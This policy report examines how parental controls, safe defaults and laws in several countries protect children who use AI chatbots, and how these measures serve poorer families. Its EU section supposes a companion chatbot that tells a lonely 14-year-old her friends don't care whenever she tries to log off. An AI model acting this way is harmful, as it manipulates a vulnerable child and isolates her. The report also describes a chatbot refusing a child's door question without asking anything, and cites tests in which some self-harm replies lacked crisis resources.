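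In 45-minute interviews, the parents looked at up to 12 invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot. For each exchange that concerned them, they explained why, how they would change the chatbot's reply, and whether they would want to know about it.

| What parents wanted to see | Parents, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| An alert when something concerning happens | 20 |
| Full transcripts afterwards | 13 |
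| A summary afterwards | 8 |
| To be present while the child uses the chatbot | 1 |

*Source: Driscoll and colleagues. Parents could want more than one.*

Some parents wanted the alert as a text message. Parents of younger children were more likely to want transcripts, which take much longer to read than an alert.

The parents disagreed about how the chatbot should reply. In one exchange, a child asked for the easiest way to open a door without a key, and the chatbot refused. One parent wanted it to tell the child that a locked door is locked for a reason. Another thought that refusing without asking any questions made the chatbot seem "broken", since the child might be locked out.

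The study probably overstates how much parents disagree, so it is weaker evidence than it looks for ITIF's view that one setting can't suit everyone. The researchers chose the final 12 exchanges by showing 66 to four other parents and keeping only realistic ones on which those parents' levels of concern differed. This would have excluded any exchange that alarmed all four equally.

Companies could also build in much of what the parents asked for. Sixteen parents wanted the chatbot to direct the child to a parent or another source of help, fourteen wanted it to ask what the child meant, and nine wanted its language and ideas to suit the child's age. A company could provide all of this without a settings menu, even to children whose parents have never heard of the study.

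The study recruited parents through a campus flier and a paid research site, which are unlikely to reach many parents who work two jobs, so it can't show what those parents would want. A useful next step would be to interview parents who have never used a chatbot, in the language they speak at home. Driscoll and colleagues also didn't ask any children, who might have had more to say about the transcripts.

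### Ten minutes and a shared phone

A mother may have ten minutes before her shift and one phone, which her 12-year-old uses in the evening. The designs between a fixed default and full parental controls differ considerably in what she would have to do.

| Design | What she has to do | Problem with the shared phone |
|---|---|---|
| Safe default that a parent can loosen | Nothing, until her child asks for a change | The default may not apply, because the account is hers |
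| One child setting for the whole device | Turn it on once | She gets a child's limits, or her child gets none |
| Age signal sent to every app | Confirm her child's age during set-up | The signal gives her age |
| Controls by text message | Read a message and reply | Her child may be holding the phone when it arrives |
| Help from a school, library or clinic | Get there, or stop at pick-up time | The helper has to find a way to separate the two users |

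The device setting is ITIF's main proposal. A parent would turn on a "child flag", and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block that content. Turning on one setting per device is far easier than linking accounts with each chatbot company. But the flag is opt-in, so it doesn't help families who never hear of it. A phone could instead ask during set-up whether a child will use it, and require an answer before continuing.

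Burtell and Thayer prefer to have app stores verify ages and pass them on to apps, which would link a child's account to a parent's by default. This could have helped in J.F.'s case, since Character.AI would have known he was 15 whatever age rating the App Store gave the app. Ma and colleagues note that California will require operating systems to send apps an age bracket by 2027. Lueks and colleagues also support solutions on the device, but warn that these give Apple and Google even more power.

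Neither a flag nor an age signal helps if the phone can't tell its users apart. The simplest remedy is a child's profile that opens with a separate code, so the mother keeps an adult's phone and her daughter gets the protections. Setting up the profile may take most of the ten minutes, but the mother would only have to do it once per phone.

Text messages avoid the menus. A company could text a parent in Vietnamese or Spanish, ask whether to block the chatbot after ten at night, and accept a one-word reply from even a very old phone. The Chilean trial showed that parents will act on a plain weekly text. But nobody seems to have tested a chatbot's controls this way, and a 12-year-old holding the phone could send the reply herself. Requiring a code would stop her, but her mother would have to remember it.

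Help in person suits parents who would get stuck at several steps. Staff could set up phones at a school parents' evening or during a clinic check-up. The London smoke alarm trial suggests that the helper should finish the setup on the spot rather than offer to come back. Staff would need time and training, though, and poorer American school districts have trained fewer of their teachers in AI. A parent with no immigration papers may also be reluctant to discuss a child's age and identity with an official.

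### When every request gets a yes

A default that parents can loosen may slowly turn back into a parental control. A teenager who wants a filter off can ask every evening, and a tired parent may give in to end the argument. The permission rule for under-16s in Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts* protects a child only if the parent considers the request.

At each of the two invented schools, the strong default reached 90% of children and left 46 harmed. Suppose parents at Oakfield let 20% of the protected children turn it off, and parents at Riverside let 50% do so. The default then covers 72% of children at Oakfield and 45% at Riverside, leaving 57 and 73 harmed. Both schools still do better than with the opt-in control, which left 65 and 90 harmed, but Riverside again has more harmed children than Oakfield.

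Making approvals harder would cause a different problem. If a parent has to link accounts and work through several screens to loosen a setting, busy families will mostly keep the strict version, while families with more time will adjust theirs. The children of busy families will stay protected, but they will also be stuck with limits that don't suit them, such as a midnight cut-off for a boy who works until eleven.

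A company could make approval quick but temporary. A father could allow one more hour tonight with a single reply, and the limit would return automatically tomorrow. Permanent changes could take longer and cover one setting at a time, so that approving a later bedtime doesn't also switch off the self-harm filter. Protections that hardly any parent would want to remove, such as giving a crisis hotline to a suicidal child, need no off switch.

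Companies record each request and how quickly the parent answers it, so they could find out whether hurried approval is a problem. If parents approve nearly everything within seconds, the default is protecting fewer children than started with it. Comparing approvals in richer and poorer areas would show whether the gap between them has returned.

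## Do laws place the duty on parents or on companies?

American app-store laws require a parent to approve a child's downloads. British, European and Australian rules mostly require companies to protect children whether or not a parent does anything. The difference matters most when no parent answers an approval request, so the table compares what happens to the child in that case.

| Law | If no parent acts | Status |
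|---|---|---|
| US children's privacy law (COPPA) | A service can't collect an under-13's personal data | In force; companies had until April 2026 to follow most of the amended rule |
| Texas app-store law | A minor can't download the app | Enforced since June 2026 while an appeal continues |
| Utah app-store law | A minor can't download the app | Starts on 6 May 2027 |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | The company must still refer suicidal users to help | In force since January 2026 |
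| UK Children's Code | High-privacy settings stay on | In full effect since September 2021 |
| UK Online Safety Act, child-safety duties | The company must still keep the most harmful content from children | In force since July 2025 |
| EU guidelines under the Digital Services Act | The recommended safe settings stay on | Published July 2025; not binding in themselves |
| Australian codes covering AI companions | The company must still keep sexual and self-harm content from children | In force since March 2026 |
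| California's AB 1043, on age signals | A child who sets up a phone alone can enter any age | Starts in January 2027 |
| Brazil's digital child-protection law | The safest settings stay on | In force since March 2026 |
| Australia's social media minimum age | Under-16s can't have an account, even with a parent's permission | In force since December 2025 |

Consent laws and parental controls fail in opposite ways when a parent does nothing. If a mother never links her ChatGPT account to her son's, he can still use the chatbot without her supervision. In Texas, he can't get an app if she never answers the app store's request for consent. That protects him from a dangerous companion chatbot, but it also keeps him from a maths tutor or a bus timetable.

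### What does a parent have to approve?

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 covers children under 13. Services aimed at these children, and other services that know a user is under 13, need a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the child's personal data. Parents can give consent by signing a form, making a card payment or talking to staff on a video call, for example. If nobody replies within a reasonable time, the service must delete the contact details it collected to request consent.

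The Federal Trade Commission amended the rule in 2025. A company now needs a parent's separate consent to pass a child's data to others for purposes that aren't integral to the service, and the Commission doesn't regard AI training as integral. A father can therefore let his daughter use a homework app without letting its maker give her chats to an AI developer for training. The Commission also allowed parents to consent by text message when a company won't disclose the data, which should help those who have no printer or bank card.

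COPPA covers only children under 13, so it doesn't cover either of the 13-year-olds in the opening example. A younger child who gives a false birth date usually isn't covered either, because a service for general audiences then doesn't know that it needs parental consent.

The app-store laws cover every minor. Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed theirs in 2025, and Alabama followed in 2026 (Hales, 2026, *App Store Accountability Act Comparison Chart*). A parent has to open an account with the app store, prove that they are an adult and link the account to the child's. The parent then has to approve each download and purchase. If an app later changes significantly, such as by adding advertisements or collecting new kinds of data, the parent has to approve it again before the child can keep using it.

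Texas bars app stores from accepting one approval for several apps. Teenagers use about 40 apps on average, so a Texas mother with two teenagers on new accounts could face 80 requests. If half of those apps make a significant change within a year, she would get another 40. Each request must include the app's age rating, the reasons for it and a description of how the app uses personal data, which helps her only if she has time to read it.

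The rules on who may approve also differ. Texas requires the app store to verify that the adult has legal authority to make decisions for the child. Hales expects this to make access harder. A grandmother who isn't the child's legal guardian may be unable to approve anything. Utah requires a verified adult but doesn't require a check of the adult's legal authority.

Texas makes an exception for apps that give direct access to emergency services, including crisis hotlines, if they collect little data and don't require an account. Utah and Louisiana removed their exceptions in 2026. A teenager in either state who wants a crisis app may have to ask the adult she is trying to get away from, but she can still phone a hotline.

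A child can also open ChatGPT in a web browser without downloading anything, or use a mother's phone, where the app store account belongs to an adult. Older accounts are another gap. Tech Times' *Texas App Store Age Verification Active* (2026) reports that Apple applied the Texas rules to accounts created from 4 June 2026 and exempted existing ones. Utah Code's *App store provider requirements* (2026) gives stores 12 months after the duties begin to check existing accounts.

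One part of these laws could help a child even if a parent does very little. App stores have to tell developers which age group a user belongs to. In Utah and Louisiana, a developer that has safety defaults must generally apply them based on the lowest age group indicated by its own data or the store's. The boy's mother would only have to make sure once that his phone account gave his correct age, 13. OpenAI would then have to put him in its teen version, even though he told ChatGPT he was 19.

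### Duties that don't wait for a parent

California's SB 243 was one of the first American laws on chatbots. It requires companies to watch for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to outside help, according to CalMatters (2025). Companies must also remind users that the replies are artificial and take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit content from children. During a continuing conversation, they must remind children to take breaks at least every three hours.

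None of this requires a linked parent, but the special protections for minors apply only when the company knows the user is a minor. The law requires the company to have a procedure for crises. In Common Sense Media's tests, run in California while SB 243 was in force, about 12% of ChatGPT's replies on suicide and self-harm gave no crisis resource. Those failures don't necessarily break the law if OpenAI had an adequate procedure that the chatbot didn't always follow.

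ITIF lists eight other states with similar requirements for chatbot conversations about suicide, including New York, Georgia and Washington. Colorado's chatbot law also bans rewards at unpredictable intervals that encourage children to keep chatting, a limit that a parent would struggle to impose.

California legislators tried to go further in 2026. SB 1119, on children's safety and companion chatbots, passed the Assembly on 31 August and went back to the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). A California Assembly analysis of one of that year's chatbot bills and a parallel measure, AB 2023, describes rules on age assurance, risk assessments, content and audits. Both bills built on a ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had proposed and then halted. Audits would help families, because parents now have to trust a company's description of its own safeguards.

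Britain's Children's Code, which covers more than chatbots, lets companies either establish users' ages with a degree of certainty that suits the risk or apply the code's protections to everyone. The second option protects children who lie about their age and families without identity documents, but companies have a commercial reason to avoid it.

The UK's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age checks for pornography and for content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines, pornography sites and services where users see each other's posts. The regulator, Ofcom, has said that the Act applies to chatbots too. But CSMaP reported in 2025 that Ofcom had also conceded that it was unsettled how companies should carry out the duties for chatbots. Unlike a website, a chatbot has no stock of pages that somebody can check, because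 it writes a new reply each time.

The European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors recommend that platforms make minors' accounts private by default, switch off features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay, and keep built-in AI chatbots from starting automatically for minors. The guidelines treat parental tools as an addition to these measures rather than a replacement, which is the right approach for families that will never use the tools. The guidelines don't clearly cover stand-alone chatbots, however, because the Digital Services Act's duty to protect minors applies to platforms that spread users' content to the public.

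Australia's industry codes deal with chatbots more directly. They require providers of AI companions to keep children away from sexual material and self-harm content, and to check ages for the riskier products. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million. Enforcement still depends on the regulator finding each service, including small foreign ones.

### One adult, once

California's AB 1043 requires less of parents than the app-store laws do. From 2027, an adult who sets up a child's phone or computer will enter the child's age or birth date. The operating system will then send the child's age group to apps that request it. The parent doesn't have to approve each app, and nobody has to show an identity document.

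AB 1043's weakness is that it relies on the age entered during set-up without requiring anyone to verify it. A 12-year-old who sets up a cousin's old phone can claim to be 30, and every app will then receive the same false age signal. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* (2025) counts AB 1043 among several laws that make technology companies gatekeepers of young people's safety, but under this law the companies depend on an age that may be false.

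Brazil combines the two approaches. Under its 2025 law, digital services that children are likely to use must have the most protective settings on by default. Social networks must link the accounts of under-16s to a parent's or guardian's account. Services also can't accept a user's stated age as proof before showing material that is illegal for minors. Linking accounts takes an adult's time, but children should get the safer settings without waiting for that.

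### Shutting children out

Australia's social media law places the duty on platforms, which have to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Parents can't consent on a child's behalf, so families with more time to manage settings gain no advantage. Platforms also have to offer a way to prove age without government ID, which matters to people who don't have any. The ban covers services built for people to interact with each other, so it doesn't stop a child from using ChatGPT.

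By mid-January 2026, platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts that they believed belonged to under-16s, according to the Australian government. But one child can have several accounts, and the figure doesn't show how many children opened new ones with a false age. In Britain, some people appear to have moved to sites that ignored the Online Safety Act's age checks. CSMaP reports that these sites had large increases in British visitors in the month after the checks began. The visit data don't separate adults from children, and neither country's figures are broken down by income, so we can't tell whether poorer children evade the rules more often, or less often because they have fewer devices.

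California's AB 1064 would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because it might have led to an effective ban on children's use of conversational bots, according to DLA Piper (2025). His objection is plausible, since no company can promise that a chatbot will never say something harmful. But a bill that required a low failure rate in testing would not have the same problem.

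Congress has considered all three approaches. The GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions and require age checks. The KIDS Act, which passed the House in June 2026, would give companies a duty to prevent and reduce harm from their design features. The CHATBOT Act would give parents tools to set time limits and turn off notifications. None had become law when ITIF reviewed them in August 2026, and any bill that doesn't pass both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

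### Does the US Constitution favour parental controls?

In one important way, American courts have placed the duty on parents. The First Amendment protects lawful speech, including a good deal of speech to minors. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to use the least restrictive way of achieving a compelling goal. A tool that each family can choose to use nearly always restricts less speech than a rule for everyone.

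The clearest example is *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), about sexual programmes that leaked through scrambled cable channels. Congress had required cable companies to block the signal fully or show the channels only late at night. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because households could ask their cable company to block the channels, even though fewer than 0.5% had done so. The majority wrote that courts "should not presume parents, given full information, will fail to act."

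That share is close to the 0.7% of minors on Snapchat who had a linked parent. The Court reasoned partly that the government hadn't shown why so few families asked, and that better publicity might have raised the number. The record on social media makes that seem less likely. Still, under strict scrutiny, the availability of a parental control can help defeat a default that would have covered everyone, even if hardly anyone uses the control.

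In 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. It applied intermediate scrutiny, a weaker test that doesn't require a state to choose the least restrictive method. Much of the dispute over app stores is about which test applies.

Judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas app-store law in December 2025. He compared it to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's permission for each teenager (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), a Fifth Circuit appeals panel let the state enforce the law while the case continues. The judges reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange. Commercial speech gets intermediate scrutiny at most, and the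 judges thought Texas would probably pass it.

The order is weaker authority than a final ruling because the judges were predicting who is likely to win, and one of the three agreed only with the result. The Washington Legal Foundation, which joined a brief against the law, objects in its *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Paxton* (2026) that app stores don't engage solely in commercial speech. The objection is serious because an app can be a newspaper or a Bible. The judges answered that selling protected works doesn't exempt a shop from ordinary rules on sales.

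They also called the burden on app stores and developers minimal, but they didn't discuss the burden on parents or what happens to a teenager whose parent doesn't reply.

The Supreme Court declined to intervene on 6 July without giving reasons. The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal in August, and the outcome depended on how the law defines app stores, according to Sellers (2026) in *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade association behind one of the Texas cases, has since sued over Alabama's law. It argues that the law requires consent to access political, educational and religious apps and can force developers to rate their own content (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Files Lawsuit Arguing Alabama’s App Store Law Likely Violates First Amendment*).

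Laws that place duties on companies can also be challenged under the First Amendment. In July 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel partly upheld a block on a separate Texas law that requires companies to filter content for minors, and the full court has agreed to rehear the case, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*. A rule barring chatbots from discussing a subject with minors would probably face a similar challenge.

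It would also raise the question of whether a chatbot's words are speech. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida said in May 2025 that she wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that they are. The case settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could decide the question. If they aren't speech, legislators will have far more freedom to require safe replies by default.

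### When does the EU ban exploiting poverty?

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The mention of economic circumstances is unusual. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban applies only if the system exploits the vulnerability, not merely if a vulnerable person uses it. The system must also materially distort the person's behaviour, on purpose or in effect, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble gives extreme poverty as an example of a relevant situation, which suggests that a below-average income alone may not qualify.

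Suppose a companion chatbot detects that a 14-year-old is lonely and, whenever she tries to log off, tells her that her friends don't care about her. If she stops seeing them and becomes seriously ill, the ban could well apply because of her age, whatever her parents earn. A regulator wouldn't need to prove that the company meant to harm her.

Suppose a company offers a good parental control that mostly richer families set up. The poorer children are less protected, but the chatbot hasn't exploited their poverty or distorted their behaviour because of it. Article 5(1)(b) therefore doesn't cover the ordinary gap in uptake described in the Oakfield and Riverside example. Lending apps that target people in debt fit the economic part of the ban better.

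### Who enforces the law, and who would see a gap?

A law can require a company to act and still leave enforcement to parents. Utah's 2026 amendments removed the attorney general's power to enforce the state's app-store law but kept families' right to sue, according to *Utah Amends App Store Accountability Act (ASAA)*. A harmed minor or a parent can claim $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher, but the family must first recognise the violation and find a lawyer.

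The change also affects the constitutional dispute. McDermott's *Effort to invalidate original Utah App Store Act voluntarily dismissed* explains that the trade association dropped its challenge and that companies may now have to wait for a family to sue before they can contest the law. Texas lets both the state and consumers take action. Louisiana's attorney general can seek up to $10,000 per violation but must first give the company 45 days to fix the problem.

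None of the laws in the table seems to require companies to report uptake or harm by household income, parents' education or language. SB 243 comes closest to measuring harm. Companies will have to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports can't include personal information about users.

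A count of referrals is hard to interpret by itself. Two companies could each report 10,000 referrals when one had missed 1,000 people who needed a referral and the other had missed 30,000. The first would have failed 9% of the people who needed one, and the second 75%. If companies also reported the share of test conversations in which their chatbot made a proper referral, readers could tell these two cases apart. They still couldn't tell whether the chatbots failed poorer children more often.

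Brazil requires the largest services to publish reports twice a year on matters such as complaints and moderation, and the EU also has transparency reports. A regulator could add the number of linked accounts by region to either set of reports without asking families about their income. The CHATBOT Act would direct the US National Science Foundation to study how chatbots affect children's social development, and researchers could record household income in the same study.
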